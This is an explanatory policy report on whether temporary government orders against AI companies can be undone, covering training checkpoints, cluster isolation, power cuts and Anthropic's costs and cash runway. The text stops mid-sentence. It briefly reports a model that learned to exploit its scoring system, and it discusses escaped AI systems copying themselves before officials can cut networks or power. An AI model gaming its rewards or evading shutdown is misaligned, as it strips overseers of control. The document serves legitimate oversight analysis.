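# Can "temporary" government orders against AI companies be undone in practice?

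## What does it mean to call an order against an AI company reversible?

A temporary government order against an AI company is one that officials intend to lift later. It requires the company to stop, suspend or isolate something it runs, which may be a model that customers already use, a model still in training, or the computers that models run on. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued such an order against Anthropic, which develops Claude, over its two most capable models. Lawmakers and researchers are now arguing about what powers officials should have in an AI emergency, such as a model breaking out of its test environment.

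One proposal would let officials act within hours, but only by taking reversible, narrowly specified actions. They could pause a model's training or cut a group of machines off from the internet, but they could not delete the model or break up the company. A narrowly specified order names a particular model, machine or activity and applies only to that.

The argument for making orders reversible is that officials would know little in the first hours of an emergency. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organization RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an AI system escaping human control should set off an emergency response. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it unclear who would use emergency shutdown powers, what they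 would shut off and when that would be justified. Officials who act this early will sometimes be wrong, and some may act in bad faith against a company they dislike. If the action is reversible, a court or a later official can undo it, and the company loses a few days.

Waiting too long to act may cause harm that can't be undone. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that losing control over AI systems more powerful than people would be irreversible and probably catastrophic. Delaying one company to avoid a possible permanent harm looks reasonable even on weak evidence, but only if the delay is short and its effects go away. Otherwise, a rule that accepts weak evidence because orders are called reversible lets officials do permanent damage.

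Several proposals contain parts of this rule. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) would let an agency order the firms that run AI infrastructure to interrupt specified activity to avert serious, imminent harm. Each order would state its reasons, limit disruption to other users, expire after a short period unless renewed, and set out the conditions for resuming. The FRONTIER Act, a bill summarized in Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), has similar provisions with specific time limits. A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, and officials can renew a final order only on a fresh finding. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would reserve an emergency power for imminent threats, subject to prompt judicial review. Other texts contain broader shutdown powers, including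 the AI Kill Switch Act, announced in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), and California's recommendations of November 2026, which are not yet law according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Article 93 of the EU AI Act also lets the European Commission have a model withdrawn.

A reversible-only rule would not cover every emergency. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions "designed for quick reset" like a trading halt on a stock exchange, from escalating measures against an AI system that is actively working to defeat its operators. The most extreme of these measures is shutting down power grids, which would cause enormous collateral damage. The rule fits little besides the circuit-breakers. Gruetzemacher also warns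 that lifting containment before anyone has removed the threat only restores the conditions that existed before containment. An order therefore has to last until the threat is removed, which may take far longer than the company can comfortably wait.

### Training runs, clusters and four kinds of order

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce or improve those numbers. The run takes place on a cluster, a large group of linked AI chips that work as one machine. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) measures a run by its total number of calculations and a cluster by its calculations per second. It cites thresholds from regulatory proposals, including 10^25 calculations for a run and 10^20 per second for a cluster. At its full theoretical speed, a cluster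 of that size would reach the training threshold in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Real clusters are slower, partly because the chips have to wait for data from one another.

Engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of a training run's full state from which it can resume. Isolating a cluster means disconnecting it from outside networks, with or without cutting its power.

AI companies already impose similar measures on themselves. Perez recounts that OpenAI could not rule out that its unfinished model Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability, so in August 2026 it moved the model into isolated test environments with restricted network access while development continued. Anthropic rolled back part of a model's training in February 2026 after finding that the model had learned to exploit its scoring system. Pausing or isolating a model is therefore an ordinary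 engineering event, but under a government order the company no longer decides when it starts or ends.

Four kinds of order cover most of what officials might do.

| Order | What stops | What can go on |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing one training run | Work on one unfinished model | Sales of finished models, other training runs |
| Isolating one cluster | All traffic between that cluster and the outside | Work inside the cluster if the power stays on, and everything on other machines |
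| Withdrawing one model from customers | Outside use of one finished model | Older models, training, internal research |
| Stopping a whole company | Training, sales and internal use of every model | Very little besides upkeep and paying bills |

These kinds roughly match the powers under discussion. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could suspend or restrict a developer's training, deployment or internal use of a model, according to *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly distinguishes restrictions on training, on later refinement of a trained model, and on inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. It adds that limits on training do little about a dangerous model that already exists. Officials dealing with such a model would order a withdrawal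 or an isolation, and those are the orders that paying customers notice.

The fourth kind closely resembles a requirement in S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. For a company that gets its income from one family of models, such a shutdown would come close to stopping the company.

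An order can also stop more than its text requires. The June 2026 order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The table therefore sorts orders by what they stop in practice.

### Legal, technical and economic reversibility

People who call an order reversible can mean three different things.

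An order is legally reversible if officials or a court can withdraw it and doing so restores the earlier legal position. Expiry dates and conditions for lifting an order are meant to make it reversible in this sense. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to rescind an order once its conditions were met or the risk had passed, and would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing.

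An order is technically reversible if the halted machines, models or services can run again as they did before. Whether they can depends heavily on how they were stopped. Perez notes that cutting the power to a running AI system may destroy or corrupt its logs. He also notes that halting a system by any method doesn't undo what it has already done elsewhere, such as sending messages or making payments.

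An order is economically reversible if the company returns to roughly the position it would have held without the order.

Suppose officials suspect a flaw in a company's programming model and order the company to withdraw it from customers for six weeks. They find no flaw and lift the order. No restriction remains, and engineers have the same model running on the same servers by that afternoon. During the third week, however, a bank that accounted for a tenth of the company's sales signed a three-year contract with a competitor. The order is reversible by the legal and technical tests but not by the economic one, because officials have no power to bring the bank back.

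*When Agents Act Unwatched*, a 2026 paper, discusses how operators can recover from the mistakes of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It recommends sorting each type of action in advance by whether its effects are reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible, and adds: "Undo should be described at the level of consequence, not only command execution." Government orders should be described the same way. Lifting an order cancels the command but leaves consequences such as the bank's new contract, which is perhaps compensable if somebody is willing to pay.

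The three senses also differ in how easily anyone can check them beforehand. A lawyer can read an order and see whether it expires, and engineers can rehearse a shutdown and a restart. Economic reversibility depends on what customers, investors and rivals will do over the following weeks, which nobody can rehearse. Confirming the first two kinds of reversibility doesn't establish the third, though it is tempting to assume it does. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends treating AI policies as provisional and building in ways to roll them back from the outset, yet it also warns that early interventions can set off a course that later regulation struggles to correct. Rolling back a policy can't by itself reverse what everyone else did while it was in force.

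### Measuring what remains after an order

Lasting damage is the gap that remains, after officials lift an order, between the company's position and the position it would have held without the order. For any date after the lifting:

lasting damage = position without the order − actual position

"Position" can be market value, monthly sales, number of customers or technical standing, as long as both terms use the same measure.

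Comparing a fast-growing company's figures from before and after an order is badly misleading because it ignores the growth the company would have had without the order. The comparison is tempting because both figures exist. For example, an invented firm has sales of 100 a month, growing 10% a month. An order interrupts its business for three months, and when it ends sales return at once to 100. A before-and-after comparison shows full recovery, but sales would have reached 133 without the order, so the lasting damage is 33 a month.

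The gap also doesn't close when growth resumes. If the firm goes back to growing 10% a month, a year later it sells 314 where it would have sold 418, and the gap has widened to 104. The firm stays three months behind its old path unless it grows faster than it did before the order.

A before-and-after comparison can also overstate an order's effect. If a company was already losing customers, and its sales would have fallen from 100 to 80 without the order, the comparison wrongly counts that decline as an effect of the order.

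The better definition requires an estimate of how the company would have done without the order, so any honest figure for lasting damage is a range. The company's own forecasts are one source, but it has an incentive to inflate them once compensation or a court case is possible. Extending the past trend is another, though very fast growth seldom continues for long. The order can distort even a comparison with rivals, which seems more objective. If rivals pick up the customers that the stopped company loses, their growth overstates what it would have achieved. If the order frightens investors away from the whole industry, the rivals suffer too, and the comparison understates the damage.

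A simpler measure is the recovery ratio, the share of the loss caused by an order that the company regains after officials lift it. Suppose a company is worth 100 before an order, 60 while the order is in force and 90 after it ends. The company lost 40 and regained 30:

recovery ratio = (90 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 30/40 = 75%

The ratio requires only three observable numbers, so it is practical for comparing cases from different industries. However, it leaves out the growth the company has forgone. If the company would have been worth 120 by the last measurement, the lasting damage is 30, even though its value is only 10 below where it started. A company that recovers to 110 has a recovery ratio of 125%, which suggests a gain, but it is still worth 10 less than it would have been.

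The ratio also doesn't reflect the size of the loss. A company that falls from 100 to 98 and returns to 98.5 has recovered only 25% of its loss, even though that loss hardly matters. When the measure is monthly sales, the ratio leaves out the sales missed during the order, even if monthly sales later recover fully. The ratio is useful as a first look, but a high ratio is weak evidence of economic reversibility when the company was growing quickly before the order.

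### How the damage outlasts the order

Lasting damage can reach a company through six channels.

- **Compute spending:** The company goes on paying for chips, buildings and electricity that it cannot fully use, and the lost computing time does not come back.
- **Funding:** Investors may delay their money or demand better terms, which matters most to a company that spends more than it earns.
- **Staff:** Researchers may leave for a competitor where they can keep working, and Rozenshtein expects that controls keeping foreign employees away from model weights would in time make it very difficult for US companies to secure foreign talent.
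- **Customers:** Businesses that move their work to another supplier during a stop may have little reason to move it back.
- **Lead over competitors:** Rivals outside the order keep training and releasing models while the stopped company stands still.
- **The signal the order sends:** Investors and customers learn that officials are willing to stop this company and may do it again, and in Rozenshtein's view a prolonged ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry.

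The first harms from an order depend on its type. When a training run is paused, current customers are unaffected, and the company mainly loses computing time and technical lead. Withdrawing a model affects customers on the first day, but research can continue inside the company. Isolating a cluster could have either effect, depending on whether the company was using it to train models or to serve them. The losses can then spread, because a company with fewer customers has less to show its investors, and a company short of money has trouble keeping its researchers. Some of these later losses may occur only after officials have lifted the order.

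## Can a paused training run or an isolated cluster resume where it stopped?

Large training runs are often interrupted and restarted, so there is much more evidence about whether a pause can be undone technically than about whether it can be undone economically. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or one every 2.8 hours. Companies that train at this scale have had to get good at resuming runs, and they would use the same tools to resume after a government order.

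### What a checkpoint has to contain

A training run advances in steps. In each step the cluster reads a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it and adjusts the weights slightly. For a run to resume exactly, the checkpoint has to hold everything that affects the next adjustment:

1. The model's weights.
2. The optimizer state. The optimizer is the rule that turns prediction errors into adjustments, and it keeps running averages of recent corrections for every weight. If engineers restored only the weights, the first adjustments after the restart would be the wrong size.
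3. The position in the training data, so that the model neither rereads text nor skips any.
4. The step number, because it sets the learning rate, which scales the adjustments. Llama 3's learning rate rose for 8,000 steps and then followed a schedule that would bring it down to a hundredth of its peak over 1.2 million steps. A run that restarted from the midpoint with its counter at zero would soon be using about twice the right learning rate.
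5. The state of the random number generators, which affect things like the order of the examples.

The weights are a small part of a full training checkpoint. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a model with 501 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 1 terabyte, but a full checkpoint from the main training run took up 7.7 terabytes.

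A paused training run can resume exactly where it stopped. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers sometimes rewind a run by several steps after changing its code, then check that the error curve repeats bit for bit. Exact resumption is harder on different machines. Reflection's engineers warn that the same random seed can produce different numbers on a different generation of chips. A run that moves to new hardware may therefore take a slightly different path, though that needn't make the finished model any worse. When Reflection moved between clusters, its engineers tested whether the differences in error averaged out to zero.

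### How much work an abrupt stop destroys

If a run stops without warning, the company loses whatever the cluster has computed since the last checkpoint. Suppose it saves one every T hours and uses N chips. The stop is equally likely to come at any point between two saves, so the time since the last save is anywhere from 0 to T, and on average T/2:

average lost work = N × T/2

Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes as an example of the relatively long intervals at which companies save training progress to remote storage. At that interval, a cluster of 10,000 chips that stopped without saving first would lose 2,500 chip-hours of work on average (10,000 chips × 0.25 hours) and 5,000 at worst. In a 60-day run, the average loss is 15 minutes out of 86,400, or about 0.02%.

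The formula leaves out the time it takes to copy a checkpoint to safe storage. If copying takes d hours, the average loss is N × (T/2 + d). With a five-minute copy, the average loss in the example is about 3,300 chip-hours. Companies can reduce this loss by saving more often. ByteDance's system can save after every step and slows training by less than 0.9%.

A training run that restarts usually loses time in addition to the lost work. In Reflection's main run, the median time from a failure to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes, and the cluster then took a median of 50 minutes to get back to 95% of its normal speed, so a typical restart took about an hour. In 19 cases the run crashed again before reaching full speed.

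An abrupt pause order would erase perhaps an hour or two of training progress in total. That loss is trivial compared with paying for idle chips during an order that lasts weeks.

### What large runs show

Meta kept Llama 3's effective training time above 90% despite 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected and 47 planned. Only three needed significant manual work. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that chips spent 93.4% of the time computing in a run spread across several data centers. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) compares this with 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. ByteDance reached up to 97% in a three-month job on 9,600 chips. The companies define useful time differently, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

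Reflection's figure was lower, at 77.0% over 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, with 103 recoveries. It rose to 92.3% in the last fifth of the run, after engineers relaunched the job with fixes. The total includes 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes. Those days are the closest thing in these reports to a pause order, because the company deliberately paused the run and later resumed it.

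Most of these stops lasted minutes or hours, but an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 or 90 days. A checkpoint doesn't decay in that time, but the computing setup around it can change. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training on a shared cluster, where each new job had to wait until enough machines were free. A run stopped for two months could lose its place in the queue. Reflection had a job crash when its access credentials expired partway through, and a long pause would make that kind of fault more likely.

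Careful engineering removes much of this risk. Reflection froze its software for the length of each run and kept a ready-made copy for relaunches. It also resized its training setup across five configurations during one run without losing any training state. A company can therefore resume on different machines if it has enough similar ones.

### Reinforcement learning and working agents

Ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is easy to pause and resume because the text never changes and everything else is inside the cluster. Reinforcement learning for agents is harder to pause and resume. The model attempts tasks in sandboxes, sealed-off computers where it edits files and runs programs. Software scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked.

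*Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the state of one attempt into the text the model has read and written, the files in the sandbox, and the programs running there. All three have to come from the same moment. Otherwise the model may have a record of fixing a file that is now broken again. A great many attempts can also be in progress together. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company DeepSeek that runs more than 380,000 sandboxes at once in a single unit.

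A sudden stop can leave an action half finished, and the software may not be able to tell whether the action took effect. Repeating it could then corrupt the attempt. Zhou and colleagues inserted faults with a probability of 0.5%, and because each attempt has many steps, about 9% of attempts were affected. In one test, the model mistook an inserted memory error for part of its task and changed what it did next.

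Restarting unfinished attempts from scratch introduces a bias. Short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption, so the surviving answers are shorter than average and the model learns to write shorter ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains this problem and DeepSeek's solution, which is to log every word fragment as the model produces it and continue from the log. Reflection instead restarts interrupted attempts from the original prompt. That is probably fine for a single government order, since Reflection's run included more than 100 million attempts and one stop would affect only those in progress, but repeated stops would be worse.

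The model itself survives an interruption. *RLAX* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning runs resumed from their last checkpoint after several real interruptions, with no visible change in their learning curves. Reflection saved a 14.5-terabyte checkpoint every two steps of its reinforcement learning run, and 89 of the 99 failures it recorded during the run resolved automatically.

Agents working for customers are the hardest to freeze, because part of their state is on other people's computers. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a way to save and restore an agent's whole environment, but restoring it closes live network connections, and the method can't guarantee identical behavior when outside services are involved. *ACRFence* (2026) adds that a restored agent tends to word its requests differently, which defeats software that looks for duplicates. Suppose an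 agent pays a supplier just before an order halts it, and engineers restore it from a copy saved a minute earlier. The agent may send the payment again in a slightly different form, and the bank would treat it as a new payment. Engineers can restart such agents, but someone has to check the unfinished tasks first.

### Cutting the network or cutting the power

If officials isolate a cluster but leave the power on, everything in its memory survives. Reflection copied its pretraining text to storage inside the cluster, so a pretraining run like that could probably continue for a while. Its reinforcement learning could not continue, because it relied on sandboxes on more than 20 other clusters, across four regions and two cloud providers. Google's run across several data centers would also lose some of its hardware if officials isolated one of them, but its software can drop a failed group of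 chips and continue with the rest.

Isolating a cluster also disrupts the other work on it. Customers lose any service that runs there, and other research stops if it needs outside data. This could affect a lot of research. ByteDance's platform, for example, handled 778,135 training jobs in three months. Safety testing can stop too. Reflection ran its model evaluations on the same sandbox service as its training, so an order that cut off the sandboxes would also have interrupted tests whose results officials might want before lifting the order.

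Cutting the power does more damage because it erases whatever is in memory, which can include the newest checkpoints. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps small, frequent saves in the memory of the training machines and moves full ones to remote storage later. This works well when one machine fails, but if the whole cluster loses power, the company has to resume from the older remote copy.

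Investigators may also lose evidence. Meta's engineers used a recorder to diagnose faults. It keeps recent communication between chips in a ring buffer, a fixed space where new entries overwrite old ones. A power cut could erase this record of the last moments before the stop unless someone copies it first. DeepSeek's sandboxes are better protected because they keep a permanent log of every command and its result.

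Companies publish little about how many machines fail to restart after a full power-down. The closest evidence comes from Reflection, where several power events made the entire fleet unusable. The company attributed most sudden machine crashes to power faults, which its provider promptly fixed. Machines returning from repair had to pass a test lasting 2 to 2.5 hours. For large jobs, Reflection used 16 of the 18 machines in each rack, so a rack could still be used if two failed. This suggests that a cold restart takes hours or days, requires some repairs, and rarely ruins a cluster. But this is one company's account, and it doesn't include a failure rate.

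Starting or stopping a whole training job can also strain the local grid. Meta found that doing so can change power use by tens of megawatts at once.

### Could officials cut the power quickly?

Probably not in the United States. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system at sufficient speed. They arrange the possible responses as a ladder with six rungs:

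1. The developer or the firm using the system monitors it.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects it from networks and cancels its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data center's operator shuts down the facility.
5. Officials force network firms to disconnect it.
6. A utility or grid operator disconnects the electricity.

Colgan and colleagues put the power cut last because it is the least precise and most costly response. It may also fail, since backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to switch to their generators during a heatwave (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Some sites also generate much of their own electricity. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's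 Colossus* describes dozens of gas turbines powering that company's expansion.

Forced network disconnection has a different weakness, because officials would have to reach many private firms and a single missed connection could be enough for the system to get out. If the companies won't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that this could take long enough for an agent to copy itself elsewhere.

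*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* calls shutting down an AI system confined to data centers "relatively technically straightforward." This is compatible with the Brown paper, because the operator of a data center can turn off its own machines easily and an outsider can't. A fast, clean stop therefore depends on the company or its data center cooperating. Without that cooperation, officials have to use slower and cruder methods, which are also harder to undo.

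### Orderly and immediate stops

*TrainMover* (2024) separates interruptions known in advance, such as maintenance, from unexpected crashes. A government order could resemble either, depending on how much notice it gives. In an orderly stop, the company would start no new tasks, let current ones finish, save a full checkpoint and the logs, confirm that copies exist outside the cluster, and only then shut down the machines.

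Most of an orderly shutdown is quick. Han and colleagues cut the time for a save to under 10 seconds, though on models far smaller than today's largest. Waiting for unfinished tasks takes longer. Zhou and colleagues measured a median of under eight minutes per attempt, but *Laminar* (2025) reports that a single complex attempt can take hours. An hour's notice would probably save nearly all the work. Data center operators are already planning orderly reductions for other reasons. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) reports that when emergencies strain the grid, OpenAI will reduce electricity use at US campuses it develops.

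Advance notice of a shutdown gives engineers time to save their work, but it also gives a dangerous system time to act. Officials could avoid most of this conflict by ordering the network cut at once and leaving the power on. The system could not reach outside computers, and engineers on site could save the checkpoint and logs before shutting anything down. The cut would still interrupt customers' tasks.

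### Which orders are technically reversible?

| Order | Can the technical state come back? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a pretraining run | Yes, with an hour or two of lost progress | A complete checkpoint in safe storage, and enough similar machines afterwards |
| Pausing a reinforcement learning run | Yes for the model, only partly for attempts in progress | Frequent checkpoints, and matching records of each attempt |
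| Isolating a cluster with the power on | Mostly | Engineers keep access, and the company can reconnect or restart work that relied on other sites |
| Cutting a cluster's power | Usually, after hours or days of tests and repairs | Checkpoints and logs stored elsewhere, and spare machines |
| Withdrawing a model from customers | Yes for the model, not for agents' unfinished tasks | The company keeps the weights and the machines to run them |
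| Stopping a whole company | Probably, but slowly | All of the above, and enough staff to restart everything |

The evidence is strongest for pretraining, with hundreds of restarts at several companies. Whether work can resume after a power cut is much less certain. Under any of these orders, a longer stop is riskier, mainly because the company may no longer have the machines or the engineers who know how to restart the work.

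## What does a stop cost each day, and when does the company run out of money?

A company that stops using its computers under a government order still has to pay for them. How long it can keep paying depends on its contracts and cash. Anthropic is a good test case because it published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and updated the figures in November.

### Why the bills continue

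AI developers rent most of their computing. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, so the customer pays for an agreed amount of capacity even if it goes unused. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains how Anthropic could leave four of its largest contracts, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the updated minimums.

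| Supplier | Commitment | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any capacity it never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | From early 2027, on 90 days' notice |

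An order against Anthropic is not a breach by Google or Amazon, so the minimums would still apply, though the contracts allow some adjustments and exceptions. Leaving SpaceXAI would be easier, but the notice period alone would cost about $9.3 billion at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, and many orders would end before the notice period did.

Some of Anthropic's power and data center contracts run for 20 years, with payments that rise annually. Its chip leases from Broadcom run for five years, so a 90-day stop would use up about 5% of a lease. Chips that a company owns lose value even while they sit idle, because newer chips do the same work for less money.

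Loan repayments matter much less, at least for Anthropic, whose fixed costs are mostly rent. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, puts its debt at $6.2 billion. Zinner describes interest-free loans from Amazon for the same amount, which are probably the same debt.

### The daily cost

Sean reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. A later amendment raised this to $70.7 billion, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Using a round $70 billion:

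$70 billion / 365 days = about $192 million a day

Besides computing, Anthropic spent about $4.5 billion on staff, offices and other costs in the third quarter, or roughly $50 million a day. That figure leaves out stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives an adjusted operating margin of 15% with the same exclusions. Revenue was $17.0 billion, so costs were about $14.4 billion, of which computing was $9.9 billion. Revenue averaged about $185 million a day over the quarter's 92 days.

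| | Per day | 18 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing commitments | $192 million | $3.5 billion | $8.6 billion | $17.3 billion |
| Staff and other costs | $50 million | $0.9 billion | $2.3 billion | $4.5 billion |
| **All bills** | **$242 million** | **$4.4 billion** | **$10.9 billion** | **$21.8 billion** |
| Revenue at the third-quarter rate | $185 million | $3.3 billion | $8.3 billion | $16.6 billion |

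The loss caused by an order is the revenue Anthropic misses, minus any costs it avoids. Its cash falls each day by its bills, minus any revenue that continues. Adding the last two rows to get a loss of $427 million a day for a complete stop would count the same money twice, because without an order Anthropic would have paid the bills from its revenue.

These figures are averages, and the actual amounts depend on when the stop happens. Anthropic's computing cost about $107 million a day in the third quarter, so a stop early in the 12 months would probably cost less than $192 million a day and one near the end would cost more. Revenue is also growing, by 47% in the third quarter, so a later stop would lose more sales. Zinner adds that the disclosed commitments include contracts that either side can cancel, so the total isn't all take-or-pay.

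### Applying this to the four kinds of order

Pausing one training run barely affects cash. Customers keep paying, and the company can use the chips for other work as long as the order covers only the run and not the whole cluster. Anthropic's prospectus describes an environment "where customer demand exceeds available compute," as Global Data Center Hub reports. The company could therefore use the freed chips to serve more customers or train another model, and might earn more for a few weeks. The pause would cost it money later, when its next model came out late.

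Isolating a cluster is more expensive because the order ties up the machines as well. If officials isolated all of the SpaceXAI capacity once SpaceXAI had delivered it, Anthropic would be paying about $100 million a day for machines that couldn't reach its customers, though some training could continue on them. Anthropic could serve the affected customers from its other suppliers' machines, but it would have to take that capacity from research. Research uses a lot of its capacity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against a total computing bill of $8.9 billion.

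The cost of withdrawing a model depends on how many customers accept an older one. Suppose a model brings in 40% of revenue, or $74 million a day, and half of that use moves to the company's other models. The company loses $37 million a day, or $3.3 billion over 90 days. The loss starts almost at once, because Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, and that many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future sales, equal to about two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its commitments to suppliers and landlords now total about $900 billion.

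An order to stop the whole company would remove all of Anthropic's revenue and leave nearly all its bills. It is the only one of the four orders that would cost Anthropic the full $242 million a day.

### Which costs the company can recover or avoid

A stop may only defer some costs. Under the Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum. It could make up for a short stop by using more capacity later if the contracts measure that shortfall over several years, but it would pay for capacity it never used if they measure it every few months.

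Anthropic can also postpone some of its chip rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes, a form of IOU, instead of cash. The annual interest rate is 9%, or 13% on notes issued during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. Interest is added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent postponed for five years would grow to $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

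The company can't recover the unused computing time. It also loses sales, because customers who pay by use don't pay for days when the service is down. Some may catch up on delayed work afterwards, but a business that needed an answer during the stop probably got it from another supplier.

A third group of costs can shift to other uses or disappear. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5.0 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter computing, about half of its computing bill, came under short-term commitments. During a long stop, Anthropic could let such contracts expire, which would slow the loss of cash considerably. But capacity is scarce, so other companies would probably take it, leaving Anthropic with a lasting shortage of machines after officials lifted the order.

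### When the cash runs out

A company becomes insolvent when it can no longer pay its bills as they fall due. For a stop lasting T days, let C be the cash the company can reach, O its daily outflow and R the daily income that continues. The stop becomes economically irreversible when:

T > C / (O − R)

If R is at least as large as O, the order never causes the company to run out of money. Anthropic is roughly in that position when officials pause a single training run. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, and *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (Eastmoney, 2026), a Chinese newswire report, puts its operating cash flow for the first nine months at $6.6 billion. The company therefore brought in about $2.7 billion of cash in the third quarter, despite reporting an operating loss.

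In a company-wide stop, R falls to zero. On September 30 Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, or $131.9 billion together:

$131.9 billion / $242 million a day = 545 days

This estimate is slightly too generous because the commitments grow. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030. After the first 12 months, computing alone averages about $320 million a day. With that increase, the cash lasts about 480 days, or 16 months.

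Anthropic then raised about $79 billion before fees from its own part of a November share sale, which extends the time until it runs out of money to about 700 days, or 23 months. On these figures, a 90-day stop of the entire company would use about a sixth of its September cash, or a tenth of its cash including the sale. Officials would have had to renew a 90-day order five times to exhaust even the September cash.

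Ortutay is less confident and expects Anthropic to run through its cash quickly if it can't raise more. That fits Anthropic's spending plans, which are based on continued revenue growth. But the company would presumably cut its planned spending if it faced a complete stop, and the calculation above includes no cuts. Sixteen months is therefore a cautious estimate of how long the September cash would last, provided that lenders and suppliers don't make things worse.

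An insolvent company would still have its model weights, and a US bankruptcy court can let it keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. But its shareholders could lose everything, and creditors could sell the models or the computing contracts to a competitor. Lifting the order after that wouldn't restore the company's earlier position.

### How lenders and investors shorten the time

The cash figure in the formula may not be fixed, because a company may also be able to draw on money that lenders have promised. In September, Anthropic had $14.8 billion of undrawn credit in addition to its cash. At $242 million a day, that would cover another 61 days if the banks still had to lend it.

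Banks attach conditions, called covenants, to a credit line. The credit agreement of Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, includes a typical one. At the end of each quarter, the company has to maintain a ratio based on its earnings over the last four quarters. A temporary order therefore affects the ratio long after the order ends. Suppose a company earns 30 a quarter and pays 10 in interest, and its lender requires yearly earnings of at least twice the interest. Normally it passes easily, at 120 to 40. Then a three-month order turns one quarter's profit into a loss of 50. Yearly earnings fall to 40, only equal to the interest, and the company fails four quarterly tests in a row even if business recovers fully the next quarter. During that year, the lender can refuse to lend or demand better terms.

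A default on one contract can also trigger a default on another. For example, the chip company AMD's credit agreement counts a missed payment on certain other large debts as a default. Under terms like these, a company that skips one payment to save cash during a stop may lose access to a separate credit line.

Many financing contracts also contain a material-adverse-change clause, which lets a lender or investor hold back money if something has seriously harmed the business since they signed. The company can argue that a temporary order doesn't qualify because the harm will pass, but the dispute may take weeks, and the company doesn't have the money in the meantime.

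Anthropic's investors have more specific conditions:

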